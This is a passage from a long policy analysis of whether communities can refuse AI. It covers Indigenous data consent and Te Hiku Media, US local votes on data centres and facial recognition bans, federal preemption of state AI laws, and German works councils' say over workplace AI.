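Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. This means states must seek a people's agreement without pressure, in advance and with full information. Article 32 has a similar rule for projects that affect their lands or resources. A government plan to open public archives to AI developers would come under Article 19, and a data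 centre that takes a people's water would come under Article 32. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that experts at the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues thought AI could help communities detect fires and illegal extraction on their land, but wanted governments to prevent land-grabbing, water exploitation and mining connected with data centres.

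The Declaration is not a treaty, and its preamble calls it "a standard of achievement". Binding treaties protect some of the same rights. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* that the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights protects the right to take part in cultural life. ILO Convention 169, a labour treaty from 1989, also requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. It binds only the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it, which include Mexico but not New Zealand. All these duties fall on states, so an AI company has to obey them only if a state turns them into national law.

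### Is consent a veto?

On one reading, the words "in order to obtain" make consent a goal. The state must negotiate honestly and try to get consent, but it may go ahead without it. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that the Declaration gives no general veto. He added that the greater the impact on a people, the stronger the presumption against proceeding without its consent.

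On the other reading, a people that can't refuse hasn't consented. Articles 19 and 32 already require the state to consult, so "consent" should add something more. Supporters of this reading also point to stricter articles, under which a state may not relocate a people or store hazardous materials on its land without consent. But those articles also support the opposing reading, because they show that the drafters knew how to write a flat prohibition and chose softer words in Articles 19 and 32.

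Courts and treaty bodies have mostly settled on a position in between, in which consent comes close to a veto when the harm is grave. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory, and consultation for smaller ones. The Human Rights Committee reached a similar result in 2009 under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in the case of a Peruvian herder who lost her grazing land after the state diverted the water.

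Training an AI model on a people's sacred stories arguably belongs in the grave category, because it is so hard to undo. The argument is weak for a list of place names. But both readings require somebody to ask first, so a company that scrapes a language from the internet without telling anyone satisfies neither.

### What an archive would need before training

Suppose a university holds 600 hours of recordings of elders telling stories. The speakers, most of them now dead, signed forms in 1985 that permitted "research". A company offers to train a speech recognition model on the recordings, and the university's lawyers see no legal obstacle.

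Advocates of *Indigenous data sovereignty* hold that a people's own laws and customs govern data about its members, lands and culture, wherever the data are. Data sovereignty usually means that data are governed by the law of the country where they are located. Two sets of principles set out the Indigenous approach. First Nations in Canada began developing OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 because the prevailing standards for scientific data encouraged sharing but did little to address power.

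| Principle | What it would require for the 600 hours |
|---|---|
| CARE: collective benefit | The community gets something it wants from the model, such as free transcription |
| CARE: authority to control | The community's own governing body decides whether to allow training, and on which recordings |
| CARE: responsibility | The company reports how it uses the recordings and helps local people learn to do the work |
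| CARE: ethics | The community's own view of harm counts, including harm from later uses such as imitating a dead elder's voice |
| OCAP: ownership | The community owns the information collectively, whatever the 1985 forms allow |
| OCAP: control | The community decides at every stage, from choosing recordings to retiring the model |
| OCAP: access | Members can hear the recordings and use the results, wherever they are kept |
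| OCAP: possession | The recordings stay on computers that the community controls, and the company trains the model there |

Possession matters most in practice. A university could promise to respect all four CARE principles, but if it held the only copy of the recordings, the community would have to rely on that promise. A community that holds the recordings itself effectively controls them, at least until it releases a copy. Neither set of principles is legally binding unless a law or contract includes it. It is also unclear who should own a model trained on the recordings, since they can't simply be taken out of the model and returned.

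In December 2023 New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, reached an outline agreement to let Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, train language tools on its archive. Ngā Taonga, which looks after the archive, then held an online meeting and spoke directly with individuals and tribes, even though all the material Te Hiku would receive had already been on the radio. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) sets out the resulting conditions. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings, and Te Hiku receives only broadcast material that carries no restrictions. Te Hiku may not reuse the material in ways the parties haven't agreed, and must let the parties review whether the tools have got better at dialects and old names.

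### The pause in Chiapas

When fifteen Mayan-language activists met in Chiapas in May 2026, they had not yet decided whether they wanted AI tools. They had prepared in two online sessions in April. Belu Ticona, a Quechua-Aymara computer scientist, taught the basics of AI, and Rosalba Gómez, a Tseltal digital strategist, led a session on accountability using real cases. At the three-day meeting in San Cristóbal de las Casas, the activists chose the topics themselves. They took positions along a spectrum of opinion, discussed questions in small groups and imagined possible futures. Facilitators wrote down what people said and edited it into a text in a collective voice. Participants turned their conclusions into messages for their own communities, some in Tsotsil and Ch'ol.

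According to Rising Voices, they also feared that AI was weakening social ties and mental health, especially among children, teenagers and older people. Because most of the content is in English, they worried that AI might make young people even less interested in Mayan languages. They couldn't find out what happens to the data people give generative AI. They also doubted that any digital technology can preserve a language, because languages stay alive when people speak them to one another. In the collective text, they wrote, "We don't want to replace community life with a digital mechanism."

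This is why the activists put understanding AI before training workshops. A workshop on using a chatbot to document Tsotsil is based on the assumption that Tsotsil speakers should use one. People who first learn how the model gets its data, and who owns it, can still decide against using it. The activists also wanted to resist the feeling that adoption is urgent and inevitable, which they felt had been imposed on places that often lack internet access.

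Fifteen activists can't decide for the Mayan peoples of Chiapas, and a meeting of digital activists will leave out many people who avoid computers. Editing the activists' views into one collective voice may also hide disagreements. As preparation for a decision, though, the meeting compares well with the hospital, where residents know only what is in the company's brochure. It lacks a next step, such as an assembly in each community with the authority to decide.

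### Te Hiku Media's choice to build

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes), represented by trustees. According to Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), elders met at a local *marae* (meeting place) in 2013 and passed two resolutions that led the organisation into digital work. It digitised thousands of hours of recordings but found that transcribing them by hand took far too long, so it decided to teach computers Māori. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes a campaign in which 2,500 people contributed 300 hours of speech in ten days.

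Te Hiku Media says it is a *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of this data, not its owner. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which is based on this idea, lets people use its speech tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values, and whoever submits a recording remains the recording's guardian. The licence for Te Hiku's transcription service, Kaituhi, forbids using the service to build Māori datasets or language models.

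Advocates of open data would object that restrictions like these slow down research and keep useful tools from other small communities. Te Hiku replies, persuasively, that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open data, whereas large companies have plenty. But taken literally, the Kaituhi rule would also restrict Māori, because another iwi would need Te Hiku's agreement to train its own model on Kaituhi's transcripts.

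The tools work well. Engineers measure speech recognition by its *word error rate*:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku cut its word error rate from 27 to 10 per cent on its own Māori test set. In a 500-word interview, that means about 50 errors instead of 135. Over the same period, Te Hiku changed the type of model and increased the training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Lee gives later figures of 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English.

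The same paper shows who can stop a release. One version of the model lost text when a second person started speaking, so the staff built a 60-minute test from radio news and trained a new version. The new version handled the change of speaker better and had a lower error rate. In the far north, people often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

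The language specialists treated this as a reason not to release the model, despite its lower error rate, because it failed the speakers it was meant for. They were willing to accept another new fault, confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to take an *h* sound literally. They added about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages, which fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

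That is a real veto, although two or three employees exercise it on behalf of five tribes. Te Hiku's independence is also limited, because it uses Nvidia's software and the state pays for much of the work. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media* lists a $13 million government investment in 2019 for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's platform for small languages. The funding runs for seven years from 2020, so it is nearly over. In March 2026, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, warned that the closure of a national Māori-language radio news service and proposed cuts of up to 30 per cent in stations' basic funding would do serious damage (Waatea News, *#national*, 2026). The government's 2026 budget then set aside $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting (Paewai, *$48m boost for Māori broadcasting*, 2026). That money may keep the radio stations going, but it isn't a commitment to fund speech models.

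### Who speaks for a people?

Under the Declaration, states should deal with peoples "through their own representative institutions", but this helps only if everyone agrees which institutions those are. Te Hiku has warned that anyone who uploads content to Google's services lets the company make new works from it. Yet *#tereo* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the Māori Language Commission, a public body, worked with Google to improve how Google's maps pronounce Māori place names. The two positions can be reconciled, since a place name is less sensitive than an elder's life story. But a company that wants approval can choose whom to ask, and it will probably choose whoever is most likely to agree.

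It might help to ask whose language or knowledge a tool uses. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, helped develop a synthetic voice in one dialect of Māori. 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025) reports that he would rather each iwi have its own voice than use a generic "pan-Māori" one. According to an IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), Keegan began talks with the three iwi to which the speaker, Katipa, belongs instead of publishing the voice, because he thinks they should be its guardians, not the university.

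This works less well for a model of the whole language, which every iwi has helped to shape. It also doesn't settle who within an iwi should have a say. Te Hiku reports that 84 per cent of the members of its five iwi live outside the far north. A meeting at the marae would miss most of them, and they may have the most need for an app to hear the language of home.

### When the data are already online

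ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori. Companies scraped the text and audio behind this ability without permission, according to the same IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (Pam, 2026). Keegan objects that Māori had no input and don't own the result, while foreign technology increasingly controls how people pass on their knowledge.

In *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus made the same complaint in July to the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. It said that governments and academics are among those who turn Indigenous knowledge into datasets. It also argued that clicking a box isn't consent, because many people won't have read or understood the terms and the knowledge isn't one person's to give away.

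Once a company has trained a model on a people's recordings and texts, they can no longer give *prior* consent. They can still ask the company to stop collecting their material, delete what is in its datasets, and make up for what it took. Deletion doesn't change the existing model, but it can still help because companies replace their models often and could train the next one without the deleted material. Finding all of the material is difficult, since a chant may survive in many copies, including in other people's videos and in datasets compiled by third parties.

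A community can lose control of its data even after giving proper consent. The social workers' Indigenous Commission gives the example of a tribal nation that agrees to take part in a company's research. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the data with the rest of its assets. Removing names offers limited protection, because members of a very small group are still easy to identify. An agreement should therefore specify who gets the data back, and who must delete the model, if the company fails or changes hands.

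### Does refusal leave a language behind?

The Māori language is already in AI systems, so refusal would only exclude Māori people from the decisions. But if speakers of a language with little text online refuse, the big models may never handle it well, and the speakers' grandchildren may talk to machines in English or Spanish. The activists in Chiapas feared that outcome from adopting AI as well as from refusing it.

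Only some communities can build their own tools. Te Hiku's volunteers gave about seven minutes of speech each. At that rate, a community of 500 speakers would record about 60 hours if everyone took part, a small fraction of the 5,000 hours that Te Hiku now uses. Papa Reo aims to let such communities work with smaller datasets. *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te Reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (Keith, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes work on Māori and Hawaiian voices that run on small devices instead of distant servers. Michael Running Wolf, whom the Indigenous Commission cites, proposes putting what a community needs for its language on a device that never connects to the internet. Nobody could scrape the contents, and the device would also suit places with poor connections.

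A community can also refuse now and agree later. Recordings it keeps safe can still train a model in ten years, probably with less data and at lower cost, but it can't easily take back what it has released. This favours waiting, provided someone records the last fluent speakers in the meantime.

### What happens if nobody asks?

UN bodies can't do much about a company that takes data without consent. UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI* summarises a 2025 Permanent Forum recommendation to UN agencies on AI as a call for the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous peoples. Grist quotes a report that found the Forum's recommendations had multiplied without any matching way to follow them up. The trust fund that supports the Forum's work fell from more than $300,000 in 2021 to less than $50,000 in 2026. The Asia caucus asked the Expert Mechanism for specific guidance on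 AI, which would be useful, but the Mechanism has no power to punish anyone. At the same session, the European Union endorsed consent and Indigenous data governance and asked how states could best achieve them (*United Nations Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, 19th Session*, 2026).

Under Article 11 of the Declaration, states should provide redress, possibly including restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent, but few have a procedure for doing so. Copyright protects a particular recording or book for a limited time, and it usually doesn't cover a language or an old story with no known author. A community can enforce a licence such as Te Hiku's against a partner who signed it and broke its terms, but it is much harder to take action against someone who scraped the data without agreeing to anything.

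National law and politics have sometimes done better. Māori radio grew out of a court case that reached the Privy Council in London and claims before the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears complaints that the New Zealand government has breached its treaty with Māori. Some tribes in the United States have passed their own data laws. New Zealand's government has also begun to use Te Hiku's licence. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes it the default for Māori cultural content that people develop with one government lab.

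The surest way for Indigenous peoples to protect their data is still to hold it themselves. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, June 2026) reports on Te Pā Tūwatawata, a Māori-run storage network independent of the government's systems. The network can't recover what companies have already copied, but a company that wants recordings stored there will have to ask for them.

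## Can towns and states refuse AI?

Whether an American town can refuse AI depends on which state it is in and what it wants to refuse. Indigenous peoples can appeal to a right of self-determination in international law, but American towns have no comparable claim. A state creates its towns and can usually take back the powers it gives them. In some states a town may do only what state law lists, while in others a "home rule" charter lets it act on local matters unless state law forbids it.

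### Land, purchases and private use

If the hospital's district were an American county, it would need a different legal power to refuse AI in each of these three ways. It might keep a company from building a data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI and other software, on nearby farmland. It might refuse to buy the ranking system for its own emergency department. Or it might forbid a nearby private clinic to use one.

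A county would normally use zoning to keep out a data centre, and states authorise zoning by statute. The City of Clarksville in Arkansas, for example, cited the state code as its authority when it added data centres to the uses allowed in its industrial districts. Texas gives its counties almost no power to zone, so people there who live outside city limits can't use zoning to stop a data centre.

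Refusing to buy the ranking system is legally easier, because the county is only a customer turning down a product. But the state can still decide for the county. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without its express permission, and a year later it gave them permission, with conditions.

Forbidding the clinic to use AI is the hardest, because it means regulating someone else's business. A few cities have tried. Portland, Oregon, restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions for legal compliance and for unlocking one's own device (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). A city in Texas couldn't do the same, because a state law in force since January 2026 displaces all local rules on the use of AI systems. This displacement of state or local law by a higher level of government is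 called *preemption*. California has fought federal preemption of its own AI laws, but its 2025 law on developers of the most capable models preempts recent local rules on how those developers manage catastrophic risks.

### The votes on data centres

Most of the local votes in 2026 concerned land. By 13 November, American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

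The votes began in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city where a company was already planning a large data centre campus. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote before the city creates a "tax incremental district" with a base value or project costs of $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). In such a district, the extra property tax from a development helps pay for its roads, pipes and other work. The measure doesn't mention computers, and it restricts future projects rather than the one that prompted it, as Katzenberger (2026) explains in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*.

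On 3 November, voters decided 41 more measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 that they approved, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would need more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A centre that drew 20 megawatts around the clock would use about as much electricity as 16,000 average American homes, so the rule would apply to most large AI projects without the city having to define AI.

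Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have favoured data centres, such as four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Opponents of data centres had to vote yes in some towns and no in others, so voters were evidently reading the questions. But nine of the 40 results against data centres were only non-binding advice to councils.

The exception that day was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a proposal to require an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. In *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), the mayor disputes that the vote was a referendum on data centres, since the rules would have covered other businesses and been expensive for a small city. They also wouldn't have affected the data centre already coming to Harwood. A supporter of the proposal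 said that project had moved so fast that residents felt "blindsided".

Clarksville, Arkansas, became the second exception on 1 December, when its voters allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The city council had approved the bonds in two ordinances in July, and residents forced a public vote by gathering 425 signatures against each. These two measures bring the year's total to 49, of which 46 went against data centres. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December on a ban on data centres that need 25 megawatts or more.

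The Clarksville result is weak evidence that residents wanted the data centre, because they were voting only on how to finance it and construction had already begun. In *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026), a resident recalls her surprise in January at seeing workers clear a wooded hillside for it, even though a friend had told her about the project. If the city wanted to know whether residents accepted the data centre, it should have asked them before the clearing began.

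State and local law also determines whether residents can force such a vote. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, distinguishes an *initiative*, which lets voters propose a new rule, from a *referendum*, which lets them veto one that lawmakers have passed. Where residents have neither, they must persuade their elected representatives, who have their own procedural rules. In Pulaski County, Arkansas, officials first thought that a one-year data center moratorium had received the ten votes it needed to pass as an emergency measure. A recount found only eight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County's Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026).

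A Dutch town had shown earlier that an ordinary election can have the same effect as a referendum. The council of Zeewolde approved a huge data centre for Meta in December 2021. Three months later, a local party that opposed it won the most seats in the municipal election. Meta paused the project that month and abandoned it in July. The town's voters weren't the only obstacle, since the national government owned some of the land and the Dutch Senate had pressed the government not to sell it.

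### A vote about water is not a vote about chatbots

Voters had more immediate concerns than AI itself, so 46 results out of 49 do not amount to a popular verdict on AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could, without contradiction, vote against a data centre that would raise her electricity bill. The towns are also not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organised around a project.

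Blocking a data centre also does not stop the use of AI in the town. A chatbot works equally well from a computer three states away, so a town that bans all data centres could still have AI in its school, police station and emergency department. A town could also host a large data centre and use no AI in its own offices.

A ban may only move a project elsewhere. If Grove City's voters reject one, the company can look for land in the next county, whose residents would live beside the project but had no vote in Grove City. This is another example of the boundary problem. But if enough towns refuse, companies will have fewer sites and higher costs, and AI might grow more slowly everywhere. No single town can cause that slowdown, and few of the measures include it as a stated purpose.

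The votes are better evidence about procedure. Grove City and Janesville, Wisconsin, required voter approval for projects above a certain size rather than banning them. In Janesville, the requirement applies to projects costing more than $450 million on one particular site. This gives voters a real veto over land use before construction starts.

### Do bans on using AI last?

Police facial recognition is a better test of whether a community can refuse to *use* AI, because cities have banned it. The software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its own departments, including the police, to use it. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed.

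San Francisco had to amend its ban on facial recognition within months because its definition was too broad. Many city employees had phones that unlocked by scanning their faces, which technically broke the ban. A hospital that banned "AI" without defining it would probably ban its spellchecker too.

Other rules ended or weakened within a few years. California forbade facial recognition in police body cameras for three years and let the ban expire at the start of 2023. Virginia's near-ban lasted one year. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council let police use it again to investigate violent offences. These reversals are consistent with self-government, because a community that can refuse a technology should also be able to change its mind, as New Orleans did openly through its elected council.

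A more serious problem is that some police forces have got around local restrictions. In May 2024, while San Francisco's ban on facial recognition was still in force, The Washington Post reported that the city's police had got other agencies to run searches for them at least five times. The department said the requests broke the ordinance, but the city didn't penalise it. In Austin, Texas, which had also restricted the technology, police received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring town's force.

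The Post reported in May 2025 that a private non-profit in New Orleans with more than 200 cameras had been scanning faces on the street for about two years and sending automatic alerts to police officers' phones. The city council's 2022 rules allowed police to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, not to scan everyone who walked past. The police chief had suspended the alerts a month before the report. In each city, police could get facial recognition results without running the software themselves.

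Still, the bans probably reduced use a great deal. New York's police, who had no such ban, used facial recognition in about 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, according to Amnesty International. New York has roughly ten times as many people as San Francisco, far too few to explain the difference between 22,000 cases and five. Reporters may have missed some searches, but even if San Francisco's police had made a hundred times as many, the ban would have prevented most of the expected use.

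A city that wants a stronger ban could forbid its staff not only to run the software but also to request or use its results, and could make them log any results they receive. The hospital's district would need a similar rule if it rejected the ranking system. Otherwise, a doctor who liked the system could still send a patient's notes to a friend at a hospital that had bought it.

### Can Washington overrule the states?

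States have much more power than towns to regulate private companies, and they have passed many of the American laws on AI. But under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by saying what states may not do. Courts can also find that federal law preempts a state law even if Congress didn't say so, either because the two conflict or because federal law regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states.

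In 2025, the House of Representatives' version of a large budget bill would have barred states and their subdivisions for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. Hung points out that this provision would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place, and would have applied whether or not a state law conflicted with federal policy. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

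President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the executive order he signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge states' AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

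An executive order can't repeal a state law. It can direct federal officials to sue a state or withhold money, but a judge decides whether the state law is invalid, and Congress normally sets the conditions on federal grants. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, makes this argument against the order. In July, he objected on similar grounds to a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission, under which federal rules would implicitly override laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict.

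The order also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, but told them not to target state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the AI a state government buys and uses. So even an administration hostile to state AI laws was not trying to make Grove City accept a data centre or make a county hospital buy a ranking system.

The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before the order.

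In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill on the most advanced AI models. It died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator, so Utah's voters don't seem to have objected to the bill. Neither state was preempted, but a legislature that expects a costly lawsuit or a loss of federal money may give up a power that a court would have let it keep.

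### A three-year bar and a narrower bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Because the ban applied to development, a state rule about how hospitals use a ranking system would probably have survived, while a rule about how the developer trains and tests the model might not have. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could have displaced several state laws, including three that regulate developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of these systems, according to Roll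 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its basic duties apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These developers would have to hire outside auditors and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

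In return, states couldn't impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate the businesses and people that use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. The company that makes the hospital's ranking system has almost certainly not spent $1 billion on AI, so the bill would matter to the hospital mainly if the company had built its product on another company's frontier model.

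### One market or fifty experiments

The case for a single federal rule is strongest for training large models. A developer trains a model once and sells it across the country. If California requires a certain safety test, the developer will probably run it on the version that Texans use too, so Californian voters have in effect made a rule for Texas. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would avoid a "patchwork of state regulations" and give developers clear rules. If fifty states ask for fifty different safety reports, engineers may also spend time on paperwork instead of safety.

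The Constitution sets a vague limit on how far one state may regulate conduct in another. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, acknowledged in testimony to a House committee that other scholars doubt this doctrine. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. A state law on AI training could survive by the same reasoning, which is one reason companies want Congress to act rather than wait for the courts.

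But a state can also affect other states by doing nothing. If a developer in a state without safety rules releases a model that helps someone attack a power grid, the blackout may be in another state. Preemption stops a strict state from setting rules for other states, but without a federal standard it leaves every state exposed to harm from the state with the weakest rules. The cost of complying with several laws is a weaker objection when the laws cover only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI than when they cover a small firm selling hiring software in thirty states.

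Hung defends state laws as experiments that let states try different rules and Congress copy those that work. But Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination, as its supporters predicted, or driven companies away, as its critics predicted.

State legislators are also easier to reach than members of Congress, and voters can remove them over an issue that would get little attention in a national campaign. This matters most when Congress has passed no general law on AI, because a state that gives up its own rules then has no such law to replace them. Hung prefers a shared system in which the federal government sets a baseline and states can add to it.

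These arguments support leaving different decisions to different levels of government. Rules about training a frontier model affect the whole country, so a national legislature has a good claim to make them. A county's choice of software for its own emergency department mainly affects the people who use that department. The same reasoning applies within a state. If Texas objects to federal officials overriding its AI laws, it needs a separate reason for stopping Austin from regulating how local landlords use AI. The "one market" argument is much weaker when a landlord's flats are all in Austin.

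### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

Trahan has already changed her position on the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. For example, if the federal law gave a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and a state law gave it three, the developer would have to report within three days. If the federal law were a ceiling instead, the developer could ignore the state's deadline.

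Many rules are harder to compare than deadlines. A state might require developers to publish the full results of their safety tests. Residents could then judge the risks, but criminals might learn which safeguards fail. Developers would argue that this law is less protective than a federal rule requiring a confidential report, and the state would argue the opposite. A federal judge would have to decide who is right, unless the bill assigns that decision to someone else.

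## What say do workers, schools and patients have?

Whatever Congress does about state AI laws, the hospital's nurses will have to work with the ranking system and its patients will have to wait in the queue. Neither group can pass a law, but a labour law, a union contract or a data protection rule may give them some power. In schools, a public authority usually decides for pupils, who are too young to vote. Five existing arrangements work quite differently:

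| Arrangement | Who decides | What they can block | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German works councils | The employer and representatives whom employees elect | Technology that can monitor employees, until both sides agree or a conciliation board rules | Labour courts |
| Writers Guild of America | Studios and the union, whose members vote on the contract | A studio's demand that a writer use AI | The union, through arbitration |
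| New York City schools | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Generative AI for younger pupils | School officials, who approve software |
| Los Angeles schools | Senior administrators | Generative AI on school devices and accounts | Administrators, who run a web filter |
| EU data protection law | EU legislators, though a person can consent to an exception | Important decisions that software makes alone | Data protection authorities and courts |

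### Works councils and monitoring

In Germany, the staff of a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must tell the council about plans to use AI, and the council can have an expert assess the system at the employer's expense. On some subjects the council also has *co-determination*, meaning the employer can't act until the council agrees. These subjects include technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this phrase to cover any system that can record what individual employees do, even if the employer doesn't intend to watch them.

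The hospital's ranking system would almost certainly qualify, because its log would record which nurse overrode a ranking and how long she took. If the hospital and the council couldn't agree, either could take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Its decision is binding. If the hospital installed the system without waiting, the council could ask a labour court to stop it. The council can therefore delay the system and bargain over it, but can't block it permanently. It might win a rule that bars managers from using the log to discipline nurses.

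This right to bargain depends on surveillance. Nurses who think the rankings are unsafe can say so during the bargaining, but concerns about patients alone don't entitle them to bargain. A supplier could avoid co-determination by removing nurses' names from the log, but the district would then lose the evidence it needs to check whether nurses or the software made the decisions.

In the first German ruling on works councils and ChatGPT, the employer avoided co-determination by not providing the software itself. A global maker of medical technology let its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to prohibit this and to make the company take its AI guidelines off the intranet. The court refused on 16 January 2024. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court found no violation because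 staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser. The employer couldn't see what they typed into their own accounts. The court also treated the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer may give without the works council's agreement.

The employer was therefore free to decide whether staff could use ChatGPT, and on what conditions. But Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the ruling to employers that provide no AI infrastructure of their own. A hospital that bought accounts for its nurses and could see how they used them would probably need the council's agreement. This gives employers a reason to prefer that staff use private accounts, even though a hospital would then have no contract protecting patient notes that nurses paste into them.

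If the hospital were a public agency, a staff council would represent the nurses under a different law. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, Zöllner (2024) reports that some observers want legislators to amend the federal law on staff councils because it has no rules on AI, and asks whether public employees really have less say as a result.

### The screenwriters' contract

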